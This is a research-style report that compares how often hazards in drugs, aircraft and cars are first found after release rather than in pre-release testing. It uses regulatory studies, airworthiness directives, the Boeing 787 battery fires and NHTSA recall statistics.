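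None of these studies can separate the effect of the approval route from the effect of the kinds of drugs approved through it. Drugs for serious diseases may be more toxic, or doctors may watch the first patients who take them more closely.

*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 through 2024 and found that the number of studies supporting an approval had steadily declined. If thinner evidence leads to more risks being found after approval, the effect may not have fully appeared yet, because many of those drugs have been on sale for less time than it typically took a drug in Downing's study to have its first event.

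### Why these figures are not the field-discovery share

All of these percentages are shares of drugs affected, and the number of affected drugs can be very different from the number of hazards. Six of the 45 drugs that gained a boxed warning in the study by Lasser and colleagues were ACE inhibitors, a family of blood-pressure drugs. All six got the same warning against use in pregnancy, so one hazard added six drugs to the total. The painkiller ketorolac gained six separate boxed warnings, for risks such as bleeding and allergic reactions, but counted as only one drug.

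Not every risk reported after approval was first found in use. Some are found in trials that companies run after approval, and others had shown signs before it. Lasser and colleagues include the antibiotic grepafloxacin among their 16 withdrawals, but the FDA had approved it despite reports of disturbed heart rhythm and two possible deaths.

The Japanese study *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* comes closer to measuring the share of hazards first found in use, because it counted risks. It followed the official risk management plans of 38 drugs for eight years after approval. At the start, the plans listed 155 "important identified risks", about four per drug. Companies later added 29 new ones and moved another 14 up from a list of potential risks. Of the final total of 198, 15% were new to the plans, or 22% including those that companies had already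 suspected.

GAO similarly found that drugs had few serious new risks compared with the number of side effects known at approval, although most of those known side effects were not serious.

The 15% is still only a rough guide to what trials miss. Some of the additions probably reflect new uses of the drugs. Plans for drugs that won further approvals during the eight years gained an average of 2.7 new safety concerns of all kinds, compared with 0.5 for the rest. The true share could also be lower because the total excludes hazards that trials found in drugs that never reached the market.

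## Drugs: new kinds of harm or known risks that proved worse

A serious warning added to a drug after approval may concern a harm that nobody had thought of, or one that researchers had suspected but could not measure. Most counts of late discoveries combine the two. GAO counted a drug as having a serious new risk if its new label warned of a harm missing from the first label or showed much greater concern about a harm doctors already knew of. It counted the heart drug tocainide, which had always carried a warning about blood disorders, because the company later put this warning in a box and added that a quarter of the reported cases of one disorder had been fatal. It also counted the antidepressant trazodone, which gained a warning about priapism, a prolonged erection that required surgery in a third of cases.

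### How to sort late discoveries

A coder can classify a hazard as known but rare if the harm appears in any of five records that existed on the day of approval, and as novel otherwise.

| Record | What counts as a match, if the late discovery is liver failure |
|---|---|
| Trial data | Liver failure, or blood tests showing liver damage |
| First label | A warning about liver injury |
| Risk management plan | Liver injury listed as an identified or potential risk |
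| Animal studies | Liver damage at doses relevant to patients |
| Similar drugs | Liver injury caused by a drug of the same family or with the same target |

The hardest decision is how closely a harm found in use must match a risk identified before release to count as already known. Abnormal liver tests should count as a sign of later liver failure because they can show the same injury at an earlier stage. A label that mentions chest pain should not count as a warning of damaged heart valves. Missing information listed in risk management plans, such as a lack of data on children or long-term use, should not count either, because it is a gap in the evidence rather than a harm.

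The coder also has to use the first version of each plan. *Risk Management Plans* describes how the drug company Janssen removed many concerns from its plans after the European Union revised its guidance in 2017. A coder who read only the latest version could conclude that a removed concern had never been raised.

### How many late discoveries were new kinds of harm

None of the studies that come closest to making this distinction checks all five records. Most compare later warnings with a single record, such as the first label or the regulator's review.

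The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, approved 184 new medicines from 2001 through 2010. European regulators later issued 90 warning letters about these medicines, and companies or regulators withdrew 5 of them, over 66 different safety problems. The agency's reviewers had published a matching concern before approval for only 15 of the 66 problems (23%). They had raised at least one safety concern about 110 of the medicines, but these were not significantly more likely than the others to have a problem later (32% compared with 24%).

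Japanese reviewers did better in a study that used a fixed list of harms. *The association between concerns toward adverse reactions during pre‐approval drug reviews* (Watanabe, Murakami and colleagues, 2018) recorded which combinations of 126 drugs and 24 reactions had caused concern before approval. Within five years, companies had added the reaction to the drug's label as clinically significant in 88 of the 406 combinations with a concern (22%), and in 93 of the 2,304 without one (4%). Combinations with a concern were therefore about five times as likely to receive a later warning. Even so, slightly more than half of the 181 warnings were for combinations that had raised no concern, because there were so many more of them.

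The reviewers' foresight varied widely by type of harm. Every concern about low blood sugar led to a warning, but none of the concerns about hepatitis or heart attacks did. About 15% of the drugs that had raised no concern about abnormal liver function still got a warning about it.

Risk management plans show more directly whether a company had suspected a risk. *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns*, the study of 38 Japanese drugs, counted 43 newly identified risks. Of these, 29 (67%) were missing from the first plans and 14 were listed as potential risks. The researchers credited safety monitoring with finding 35 and trials of new uses with finding 8, although they assumed that monitoring was responsible unless an official review mentioned a trial. The first plans listed 119 potential risks, including the 14 later confirmed. After eight years, companies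 had neither confirmed nor ruled out the other 105.

European companies were also slow to resolve uncertainties about their drugs' safety. *Risk management plans as a tool for proactive pharmacovigilance* (2014) followed the plans for 48 drugs. The plans began with more than 600 safety concerns, 74% of them potential risks or missing information, according to an interview in World Pharmaceuticals with Niels Vermeer, one of the researchers. Five years after approval, companies had resolved 20.7% of these uncertainties but had added new ones at a similar rate, so the total hardly changed. Vermeer suggested that five years may be too short to study harms such as cancer.

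An earlier analysis of 17 biologicals, *Development of safety concerns within RMPs after approval* (Vermeer, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2013), allows a rough split between new harms and known risks that proved worse. Companies changed 43 of the 251 concerns in the first risk management plans (RMPs) and added 59 new ones, including 21 identified risks. Twenty of the 43 changes were deletions, so at most 23 of the original concerns can have become identified risks. Therefore, at least 48% of the risks newly classed as identified (21 of at most 44) had not been in the first plans.

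The result is similar for drug labels. *Analysis of Safety-Related Regulatory Actions for New Drugs in Japan* (Fujikawa and Ono, 2017) covers 338 drugs approved from 2004 through 2014. Japanese cases led to a major safety action for 89 of them. For 56 of those 89, at least one action added a serious reaction that was not on the first label.

| Drugs | Record checked | Late discoveries missing from that record |
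|---|---|---|
| 184 approved in the EU, 2001–10 | Regulator's published concerns | 51 of 66 problems (77%) |
| 38 approved in Japan, 2014 | First risk management plan | 29 of 43 risks (67%) |
| 338 approved in Japan, 2004–14 (Fujikawa and Ono) | First label | 56 of 89 drugs (63%) |
| 126 approved in Japan, 2004–09 (Watanabe and colleagues) | Reviewers' concerns about 24 reactions | 93 of 181 warnings (51%) |
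| 17 biologicals approved in the EU, 2005–09 (Vermeer and colleagues) | First risk management plan | At least 21 of 44 risks (48%) |

The share of novel hazards is probably lower than most of these figures, because a harm missing from one record may appear in another. For example, a company might leave a finding from an animal study out of its risk management plan. The figure from Watanabe and colleagues, however, could be too low, because a list of 24 reactions chosen in advance is unlikely to include an unusual harm.

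The European reviews therefore suggest that at least about a quarter of serious late discoveries were known but rare hazards, and the other studies are consistent with a share of half or more. None of these sources gives a firm minimum for the share that were new. The US health department's objections to the GAO report also suggest that many late discoveries concern known harms. The department said that 6 of the 12 heart drugs GAO had counted showed no new adverse event, so at most half would have had a new kind of harm.

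### Why warnings and reports do not settle the matter

*New and incremental FDA black box warnings from 2008 to 2015* classified 111 boxed warnings issued after approval. Of these, 32 (29%) were new, 35 (32%) were major updates and 44 (40%) were minor updates. The share that involved a new kind of harm could be higher or lower than 29%, because a new box may contain a risk that was already elsewhere on the label, and a major update may add a new harm to an old box.

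According to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on reports of individual cases. Such reports can reveal a new harm or show that a suspected one is more serious than it seemed, so this figure does not show how many of the actions concerned new harms.

One study suggests that some of the hazards were already known. Researchers traced the evidence behind 189 safety issues that emerged over ten years for drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Changes that applied to a whole class of drugs prompted 17.5% of the additions to boxed warnings and the main warnings section. In those cases, the evidence usually came from a similar drug. Anyone classifying these hazards as known would still have to check the dates, because the harm might have been found in the similar drug only after the newer one was on sale.

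FDA economists and safety staff also checked whether data available at approval could predict later safety problems. They studied more than 200 drugs. Companies later withdrew 11 of these for safety reasons, and 30 gained boxed warnings, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. The size of the trials did not predict either outcome, but Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found more serious events among drugs that already had a boxed warning or had received a priority review. They concluded that reviewers apparently could not have foreseen these events from the data they had. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the researchers tested only information that was easy to turn into numbers and could easily have missed a warning sign in a few patients'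 blood tests.

### Troglitazone and fenfluramine

Trials of the diabetes drug troglitazone showed warning signs of liver damage before its US approval in January 1997. About 2% of patients who took it had liver enzyme levels more than three times the upper limit of normal, compared with 0.6% of those on a placebo. Damaged liver cells release these enzymes into the blood, although the levels often return to normal without treatment. Two of roughly 2,500 patients developed jaundice, a sign of more serious injury, but both recovered. No patient had liver failure, which by the rule of three was compatible with a liver failure rate as high as about 1 in 830.

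The jaundice cases allow a better estimate. Liver specialists use a rule of thumb that about one in ten patients who develop jaundice from this type of drug injury will die or need a transplant. Two cases in 2,500 patients is 1 in 1,250, so by this rule about 1 in 12,500 would have liver failure. At that rate, a trial of 2,500 patients would have only an 18% chance of including at least one case, but if a million people took the drug, about 80 would have liver failure.

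Doctors began reporting liver failure within months of the launch. By the end of 1997 the drug had a boxed warning and a recommendation for regular liver tests, and its seller in Britain had withdrawn it. It stayed on sale in the US until March 2000, by which time two related drugs that seemed safer for the liver were available. A coder would class the hazard as known but rare, because this type of injury had appeared in the trials, but they were too small to show how severe it could be.

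Fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant, was on sale in the US for more than twenty years before anyone there recognised that it damaged heart valves. Its use grew rapidly in the 1990s, when doctors began prescribing it with another diet drug, phentermine. In 1997 doctors at the Mayo Clinic and in Fargo, North Dakota, described an unusual form of valve disease in 24 women who had taken the combination. Most were too young for doctors to expect valve disease. Some needed surgery, which let the doctors examine the damaged valves directly.

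The FDA then collected heart ultrasound results from other people who had taken fenfluramine or a closely related drug, and about 30% had abnormal valves even though they had no symptoms. The companies withdrew both drugs that September. The results came from clinics without a proper comparison group, so the 30% figure probably overstated the risk, but valve damage was clearly far more common than one in 10,000. The earlier trials could have detected harm this common if doctors had scanned the patients' hearts, but they had no reason to because the recognised danger was high blood pressure in the lungs.

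Valve damage was a novel hazard by four of the five tests, and the fifth is debatable. The damaged valves looked like those of some patients who had taken ergot drugs for migraine or had tumours that release serotonin, a chemical messenger. Fenfluramine also acts on serotonin, and researchers later traced the damage to a particular serotonin receptor. A coder who compares fenfluramine only with other appetite suppressants would call the hazard novel, but one who compares it with all drugs that act on serotonin might not. The coder should define "similar drug" before looking at the cases, because a connection that is obvious after a discovery may not have occurred to anyone beforehand.

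The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab is a borderline case between a new kind of harm and a known risk that proved worse. Doctors already knew that a rare and often fatal brain infection could strike people with weakened immune systems. In 2005 three patients taking natalizumab developed it, and the company withdrew the drug. The infection is so unusual that three cases were enough to raise the alarm. Researchers then examined about 3,000 patients and put the risk at 1 in 1,000, and the drug returned in 2006 with strict controls, according to World Pharmaceuticals. Whether the harm counts as new depends on whether the coder treats other drugs that affect the immune system as similar to natalizumab.

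### Do drugs that work in unfamiliar ways bring more surprises?

If hazards are harder to predict when people do not understand the thing that causes them, drugs with an unknown mechanism should produce more novel harms. Testing such drugs would be the closest comparison in medicine to testing an AI model whose developers cannot explain its behaviour. The available studies instead cover drugs with a new mechanism, which is not the same as an unknown one. Chemists may have designed the first drug of its kind around a target they understood well, and doctors have used some old drugs for decades without knowing how they work.

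New mechanisms seem to be associated with more unexpected reactions. Fujikawa and Ono found that the first drug in Japan with a given mechanism faced safety actions of all kinds at almost the same rate as other drugs (0.98 times). However, it faced actions over reactions missing from the first label at 1.8 to 2.3 times the rate of other drugs, depending on which other factors they adjusted for, and only the higher estimates were statistically significant. When they added drugs with the same mechanism that followed within three years, the rate was 2.8 times as high. They suggest that regulators often act on a whole group of drugs after finding a side effect that its members share.

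Each additional year between a drug's first launch anywhere in the world and its launch in Japan lowered the rate of safety actions by about 10%. Use in other countries had presumably already revealed some of the hazards, so Japanese companies could list them on the first label.

Studies that count all serious safety problems together give less clear results. Mol, Arnardottir and colleagues (2013), in *Post-approval safety issues with innovative drugs*, graded 279 drugs approved in Europe by how innovative they were. Serious problems emerged for 25% of the most important innovations and 14% of the non-innovative drugs. After adjustment, the rate for the first group was 1.76 times that for the second, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.82 to 3.77, which is compatible with no difference or a large one. Researchers in Japan found that the first drugs in a class had 1.87 times the odds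 of a major safety action specific to that drug, with an interval from 1.06 to 3.31.

*Comprehensive evaluation of post-approval regulatory actions during the drug lifecycle* (2021) followed 40 drugs for about ten years after their approval in Europe. Six of them had at most two major regulatory actions despite fairly wide use, and five of those six belonged to classes that doctors had used for many years. But dronedarone, a heart rhythm drug related to the older amiodarone, accounted for 3 of the study's 14 warning letters, and regulators restricted it to patients for whom other treatments were unsuitable.

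Knowing what a drug acts on can also help researchers predict its side effects. One group trained a machine-learning model on the records of drugs that bind to similar targets, and used it to predict harms that were missing from a new drug's label at approval. This method doesn't work for a drug whose targets are unknown. To test directly whether such drugs cause more unexpected harms, researchers could sort drugs by whether scientists could explain at approval how they worked, then apply the five checks to every serious harm found later.

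## Aircraft: what airworthiness directives record

Aviation authorities issue a legal order, called an airworthiness directive, when they find that an aircraft type is unsafe. US directives give the reason in a standard sentence, which often shows whether the hazard was found in use. Drug labels seldom show this. In a small sample of recent directives, two thirds of the new ones followed a report of a failure or defect. The rest followed an analysis, a finding or a change to maintenance rules.

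### Certification and the one-in-a-billion target

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design, before airlines can carry passengers in a new kind of aircraft. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on the tests and analyses that will show that the design meets the safety rules. The FAA writes extra rules for any novel feature that the existing rules do not cover. FAA engineers, or company employees acting on the agency's behalf, then check the results. The Boeing 787 took more than eight years from application to approval, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire, Japan Airlines Boeing 787-8, JA829J* (2014), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

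The worse a failure's consequences, the rarer it has to be. A catastrophic failure, which normally destroys the aircraft and kills many people, must be "extremely improbable", meaning a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. For a hazardous failure, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is one in 10 million.

No test programme is long enough to demonstrate a rate of one in a billion, so manufacturers rely on analysis. They list the ways a system could endanger the aircraft, trace each one to the failures that could cause it, and combine the failure rates of the parts involved.

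### When the FAA orders a correction

Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any failure or defect they learn of in their products. Other warnings come from mechanics, owners and foreign authorities, according to *Keeping 'em flying*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* says that the agency issues a directive when an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. A fault confined to one aircraft therefore does not qualify. Products include aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances, and nobody may legally operate one that does not comply with a directive that applies to it. The cost of compliance varies widely. AOPA cites an $85 inspection of the seat rails in Cessna aircraft and a directive on engine cylinders that cost owners about $11,500 per engine.

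The FAA issues more than 300 directives a year, according to *Aircraft Certification by the Numbers*, a page it last updated in 2022. The total for 2025 was probably similar, judging by serial numbers. A directive from early that year is number 22937 and one from late December is number 23225, a difference of 288. The long-run average is higher, at nearly 400 a year, based on the 12,805 directives published between 1994 and 2026 that are listed by AI Analytics, a data company.

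### What prompted 21 recent directives

New directives usually include a sentence that begins "This AD was prompted by", which researchers can use to sort them. The count below covers 21 directives published between February 2025 and mid-2026. They came from web searches rather than a random draw, and 11 concern helicopters, so the count illustrates the method and is not an estimate for all directives. Nine replaced earlier directives, and the other 12 were new.

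Four of the new directives followed failures in flight or on landing:

- A rod that controls the main rotor blades broke on an Airbus H160 helicopter.
- Another Airbus helicopter lost its horizontal stabiliser, a small wing near the tail.
- Two main electrical supplies failed together as a Dassault business jet approached to land.
- A Boeing 717 landed with its nose wheel up after a part of the landing gear failed.

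Another four directives followed reports of defects that had not necessarily caused a failure in flight. The reports concerned cracked brake pedal tubes on Leonardo helicopters, overtightened rotor control bolts, a gap in the fittings that hold a helicopter's main gearbox, and a resistance measurement on an older Airbus helicopter.

In three cases the FAA cited an analysis or finding: a calculation that Airbus A320-family aircraft might have less margin against unstable vibration than intended, a conclusion by Rolls-Royce about the compressor in its Trent 1000 engine, and the discovery of a problem with the conditions in which airlines could dispatch certain ATR turboprops. The last of the 12 followed the manufacturer's decision to shorten the inspection intervals for a Cessna business jet.

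| What prompted the new directive | Number | Was the hazard found in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in flight or on landing | 4 | Yes |
| Report of another defect | 4 | Probably, although a factory inspection could also have found it |
| Analysis or finding | 3 | Unclear, because a problem in service may have led to the analysis |
| Tighter maintenance limits | 1 | Unclear, for the same reason |

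The hazard was clearly first found in use in 4 of the 12 cases (33%). The count rises to 8 (67%) if all the reports came from aircraft in service. Even if the 12 cases had been a random sample, finding 8 would be consistent with a true share from 35% to 90%. A researcher who drew 200 new directives at random from the full list could estimate the share to within about 7 percentage points. Reading the longer explanation in each directive would settle many of the unclear cases.

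### Why directives are not a count of missed hazards

One hazard can lead to several directives. In 2017 the FAA ordered repeated inspections for cracks in the cabin floor of the Airbus A321, and in 2025 it replaced that directive. In 2024 it ordered changes to the emergency floats on a Leonardo helicopter, then decided that more replacements were necessary. It replaced another directive, on metal particles in helicopter gearboxes, after about a year. A count of hazards should leave out replacement directives unless they cover a new hazard.

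The FAA also often acts on notices from the foreign authority responsible for a design. At least 8 of the 12 new directives carry a code for such a notice. Adding the US and European lists would therefore count many hazards twice.

Some directives concern faults that no test of the design could find. An over-tightened bolt is a mistake in assembly or maintenance, and the prototype that the manufacturer tested may not have had it. Cracks can take decades of flying to appear. Passengers are exposed to these hazards, but they provide little evidence of how well certification tests reveal dangerous designs. A count meant to judge the tests should separate design faults, production faults and wear.

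The largest gap is that directives cover only hazards that remained after certification. In September 2009, for example, batteries for the 787 leaked during two development tests, and engineers added seals to the case. Testing found this problem, but no directive recorded it because the aircraft was not yet in service. The 33% and 67% are therefore versions of the field-triggered share of corrections, not the field-discovery share.

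### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. A mechanic found flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. Nine days later, the main battery on an All Nippon Airways 787, which was the same model of battery, overheated in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Neither event killed anyone. On the day of the second event, the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded the US fleet of 787s.

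Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent (release gas, smoke or liquid) about once in 10 million flight hours. The 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours in total when the second such event happened. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The actual rate was nearly 400 times the predicted one. The Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigated the second event, later counted three cases of overheating cells in less than 250,000 hours, which is still at least 120 times the predicted rate.

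Lithium-ion batteries were already known to catch fire. The FAA had noted in 2006 that they were much more likely than older types to go into thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster and faster. One of its nine extra rules for the 787's batteries required the design to prevent this. By the test applied to drugs, the hazard was known but rare, and Boeing and its suppliers underestimated both how often it would happen and how severe it would be.

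The estimate of how often venting would occur came from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery. It had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. That may well have been enough cells to support the estimate. Each 787 battery has eight cells, so if the estimate applied to each battery, it meant one venting in 80 million cell hours. By the rule of three, 240 million cell hours without a failure would support that figure, and 14,000 cells would reach this total in about two years of continuous use.

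The weak point was the assumption that the industrial cells had worked in similar conditions. The NTSB found no documented comparison of how industrial and aircraft batteries were used. It noted that an aircraft battery goes through changes in altitude that an industrial one does not, which could cause new kinds of failure or make known ones more frequent.

Boeing based its estimate of how severe a battery failure could be mainly on one experiment. In 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of an early version of the battery to create a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. Boeing concluded that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to the others or start a fire. Its safety assessment treated overcharging as the only known way the battery could catch fire.

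Investigators repeated the nail test after the two events. They varied the temperature and whether the battery's metal case was grounded (electrically connected to its surroundings), as it is in the aircraft.

| Who ran the test | Temperature | Case grounded? | Did other cells overheat and vent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 10–15°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | No | No |
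| Japanese investigators | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 70°C | Yes | Yes |
| NTSB and the testing company UL | 70°C | No | Yes |

In these tests, either a hot battery or a grounded case was enough to make the failure spread, although too few tests were run to show how reliably this happens. GS Yuasa's experiment used neither a hot battery nor a grounded case, even though the battery's official maximum operating temperature was 70°C. Boeing had used the same maximum for older nickel-cadmium batteries, but the NTSB found that the new cells began to heat themselves at 62°C.

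Later tests did not correct the mistake. Because Boeing assumed that a failure would stay in one cell, its specification did not say how the battery should perform if a cell went into thermal runaway, so nobody saw a need for a certification test of this. The formal tests covered external short circuits, overcharging and other abuse, but none forced a cell into runaway. In 2009 a cell vented during a different test and its neighbours survived, but the NTSB thought this was poor evidence because the engineers had not designed that test to show whether a failure would spread.

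The NTSB also visited the factory, where it saw that welding could leave metal debris in the cells. The inspection process could not reliably detect this debris or wrinkles in the cells' internal layers, and either could cause a short circuit. A better design test would have shown what happens after a short circuit, but not how often the factory produced cells prone to one.

### Downer's explanation of why airliners are reliable

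Airliners are very safe, even though tests cannot prove it. According to the FAA, US airlines made 90 million flights in the ten years to 2022 with a single fatality. That count excludes foreign airlines, and therefore the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2023) and an earlier paper, *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), that airliners are reliable because their designs change slowly and engineers study failures in service. He argues that tests and calculations alone could not have made them this reliable.

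Downer points out that a test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and engineers have to judge which ways those are. For example, certification tests include firing freshly killed birds into a running engine, and experts still disagree about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. Small errors in these judgments hardly matter for a product that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours, but if it is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, engineers would have to anticipate combinations of events so rare that nobody has ever seen them. Downer calls the accidents that result from such errors "rational" because they come from beliefs that were reasonable but wrong.

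Airliners that regulators certify as extremely reliable usually prove to be so in service, although by this reasoning regulators should often be wrong. Downer attributes the regulators' success to how little new airliners differ from earlier ones. Regulators know how the earlier models performed, check that the changes are unlikely to make the new one less reliable, and expect a similar record. Manufacturers also wait before adopting new technologies such as electronic flight controls and composite materials, which air forces had used for decades before airliners had them.

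The industry also learns from its failures. Two de Havilland Comets, early British jet airliners, broke up in 1953 and 1954. Investigators found that metal fatigue had started at the corners of the square windows, a problem that pressure tests on the ground had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Downer argues that such lessons tend to be specific to a design, so they lose much of their value if the next aircraft is very different. When designs change little, engineers can keep applying old lessons and learn more from the rare problems that a huge number of flights exposes.

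Concorde is Downer's main example of a manufacturer breaking the pattern. The supersonic airliner had an unusual wing and new alloys, and it cruised much higher than other airliners. It made only about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal crash in 2000. A single crash is compatible with a true crash rate between roughly 1 in 9,000 flights and 1 in 2 million. Downer cites an estimate for ordinary airliners that works out to about a 1 in 10 million chance of death per flight, so Concorde was very probably more dangerous. But one accident cannot show that the novel design was the reason.

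The FAA's priorities fit his account. In 1998 the part of the agency that certifies aircraft ranked the safety of aircraft already in service first and the certification of new ones third, according to the US National Academies. The 787's battery also fits, because it was one of the few parts of the aircraft with almost no history in civil aviation.

It is less clear how much a design can change before its history stops being a guide. Downer acknowledges Slayton and Spinardi's finding that many aviation engineers regard the move to composite materials as radical. He replies that this shows how cautious the industry is about what it considers radical. He may be right, but his reply makes his theory hard to test, because almost any successful innovation can be called small afterwards. A fair test would require researchers to measure a design's novelty before they know the aircraft's safety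 record.

### What certification engineers can answer

The National Academies judged the certification process highly effective because malfunctions of aircraft systems contribute little to the accident rate. Downer also accepts that airliners are reliable and disagrees only about why.

A better reply is that certification is one way the industry learns. The National Academies also found that problems in service had often led to better certification standards. After the 787 fires, an industry committee began revising its battery standard and planned to add a test that forces a single cell into thermal runaway. The next manufacturer to make the same mistake should therefore discover it in a laboratory. On this view, today's tests reflect much of the experience that Downer credits, so it makes little sense to ask whether testing or experience made airliners safe.

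Engineers can also argue that the 787 fires show a failure to follow good practice rather than a limit on what testing can find. Boeing said it had used draft FAA guidance, which advised extra caution in the analysis or the design whenever engineers could not fully justify an important assumption. The NTSB thought that if Boeing had allowed for a failure spreading between cells, reviewers would probably have demanded either more tests or a design that could withstand it. But Boeing's reviewers and the FAA's both checked the safety assessment without noticing that it had not followed the guidance, so good guidance is only a partial answer.

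The repair shows how engineers can protect passengers without correctly predicting a failure rate. Boeing changed the battery to make short circuits less likely to spread, and also put it in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure is meant to work even if every cell overheats. Japan's civil aviation bureau reported that when a battery on a parked Japan Airlines 787 later had a problem, residue appeared around the external vent, but inspectors found no damage next to the enclosure. To design this kind of containment, engineers need to know what could go wrong, but not how often. This approach would not have helped the Comet, because its designers did not know that the cabin itself would crack.

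## Cars: whether recalls begin with field reports or manufacturers' tests

Regulators publish detailed figures on what was wrong with recalled cars, but not on who first noticed the problem. In the US, 13.6% of recalls from 2005 to 2025 followed action by the regulator. Such action sometimes indicates that drivers found the hazard, but many of the other recalls also began with customers' complaints. Japanese records suggest that how hazards are found varies with the size of the recall. In a list of 100 recalls for manufacturing faults, most covered few vehicles and had no reported malfunction, while nearly all the large ones involved failures in use.

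### What leads to a recall

The US government does not approve cars before they go on sale. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), monitors them only once they are on the market, as Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) explain in *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*. It acts mainly in response to complaints from people who believe a vehicle put them in danger. NHTSA staff score each complaint from 1 to 5, based on how badly the fault could hurt someone and how hard it is for a driver to notice. A score of 5 is grounds for an investigation. Staff consider lower-scoring complaints together with further evidence before deciding whether to investigate.

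Some of that evidence comes from manufacturers, which must regularly send NHTSA early warning data. These data include property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, according to the transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG). A large investigation can draw on hundreds of complaints. When NHTSA began an engineering analysis in August 2026 of engines that had failed after a recall repair, it listed 690 complaints in its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026).

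A US manufacturer has to recall vehicles if it determines that they have a safety defect or do not meet a federal safety standard. It then files a Part 573 report, named after the regulation that requires it. For a defect, the report includes a chronology of the events that led to the decision, such as the first warranty claim or crash report. The chronology is the best public record of how the company learned of the hazard.

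In Japan, a manufacturer or importer notifies the transport ministry when a fault in design or manufacture causes vehicles to break the safety standards, or could cause them to. The notice gives the cause, the numbers of vehicles, malfunctions and accidents, and whether the company learned of the problem from the market, from inside the company or from the ministry. A researcher could use this last entry to count defects found in the field, but would have to collect it from the individual notices. *令和6年度リコール届出内容の分析結果について* (Japan's transport ministry, 2026), an analysis of the recalls filed in fiscal 2024, has sections on causes, vehicle parts and timing but none on how defects came to light.

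### Recalls that the US regulator influenced

NHTSA calls a recall "influenced" if it followed the agency's action, and "uninfluenced" if the manufacturer began it alone. The totals for 2005 to 2025 come from NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026).

| | Total | Influenced | Influenced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recalls | 16,931 | 2,301 | 13.6% |
| Recalls for a safety defect | 13,800 | 1,736 | 12.6% |
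| Recalls for breaking a safety standard | 3,131 | 565 | 18.0% |
| Items recalled | 732 million | 324 million | 44.2% |

The items are mostly vehicles, but also include tyres, child seats and other equipment. Influenced recalls covered about 141,000 items on average, five times the average for other recalls. Part of the difference comes from the Takata air bag recalls, but influenced recalls still account for 38% of items when 2015 and 2016, the two years with the most recalled items, are left out.

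The agency's part in a recall may reflect the cost of the repair more than who discovered the fault. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, studied recalls by the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998. Manufacturers were more likely to begin inexpensive recalls, while the government tended to begin larger ones and those involving older models or financially weak companies. The government's recalls also involved less hazardous defects, so a high share of agency-influenced recalls would not mean that the agency was catching the most dangerous defects.

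The label "influenced" also doesn't reliably show whether a hazard was found in use. Customers may have found the hazard behind an uninfluenced recall, as when a company receives 50 warranty claims about failing steering and recalls the cars before NHTSA asks about them. An influenced recall can start with a test, such as one in which NHTSA finds that a new car's seat belt breaks a safety standard.

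The figure for defects is the most useful because complaints prompt most of NHTSA's defect investigations. It suggests that drivers were the first to find at least about one in eight of the defects that led to recalls. This minimum is uncertain because manufacturers may have noticed some of those defects before anyone complained. The true share could be several times higher, since recalls that manufacturers start themselves often rest on warranty claims and complaints too.

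Changes over time show that the influenced share has little to do with discovery. It fell from 26% in 2005–2010 to 4% in 2020–2024, while the number of recalls rose from about 670 a year to 1,020. In 2025 it rose to 12%. Drivers' share of discoveries is unlikely to have fallen by five sixths and then nearly tripled in a year. More likely, the regulator changed how hard it pressed companies, or companies changed how readily they acted without pressure.

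Complaints to the regulator are also an incomplete guide to how recalls begin. In *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues built a statistical system to detect unusual rises in complaints about a particular part of a particular model. It found 15,490 such rises in NHTSA's records, half of them involving eight complaints or fewer. Many recalls happened without a rise, and many of the rises detected did not lead to a recall. Recalls without a rise may still have begun in the field, because owners whose cars break down are likely to take them to a dealer and may never complain to NHTSA.

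Recall totals also overstate how many vehicles turn out to be defective. Bates, Oliver and colleagues (2004), in *Motor Vehicle Recalls*, found that UK recalls from 1992 to 2002 covered 10.8 million vehicles, equal to 47% of those registered in the period. But some vehicles were recalled several times, and if the overlap was as large as possible, only 12% were ever recalled. Carmakers told the researchers that the true figure was about 25%. This percentage is a version of the affected-product share, counting each vehicle as a product, and it includes recalls for trivial faults as well as deadly ones.

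### Sorting recalls by their chronologies

US filings contain enough detail to separate the two kinds of discovery. Ni and Huang (2018), in *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry*, classified recalls by the six largest carmakers in the US from 2000 to 2012 according to whether the first report came from inside or outside the company. They wanted to explain why some recalls take so long, and found that recalls first reported from outside took longer.

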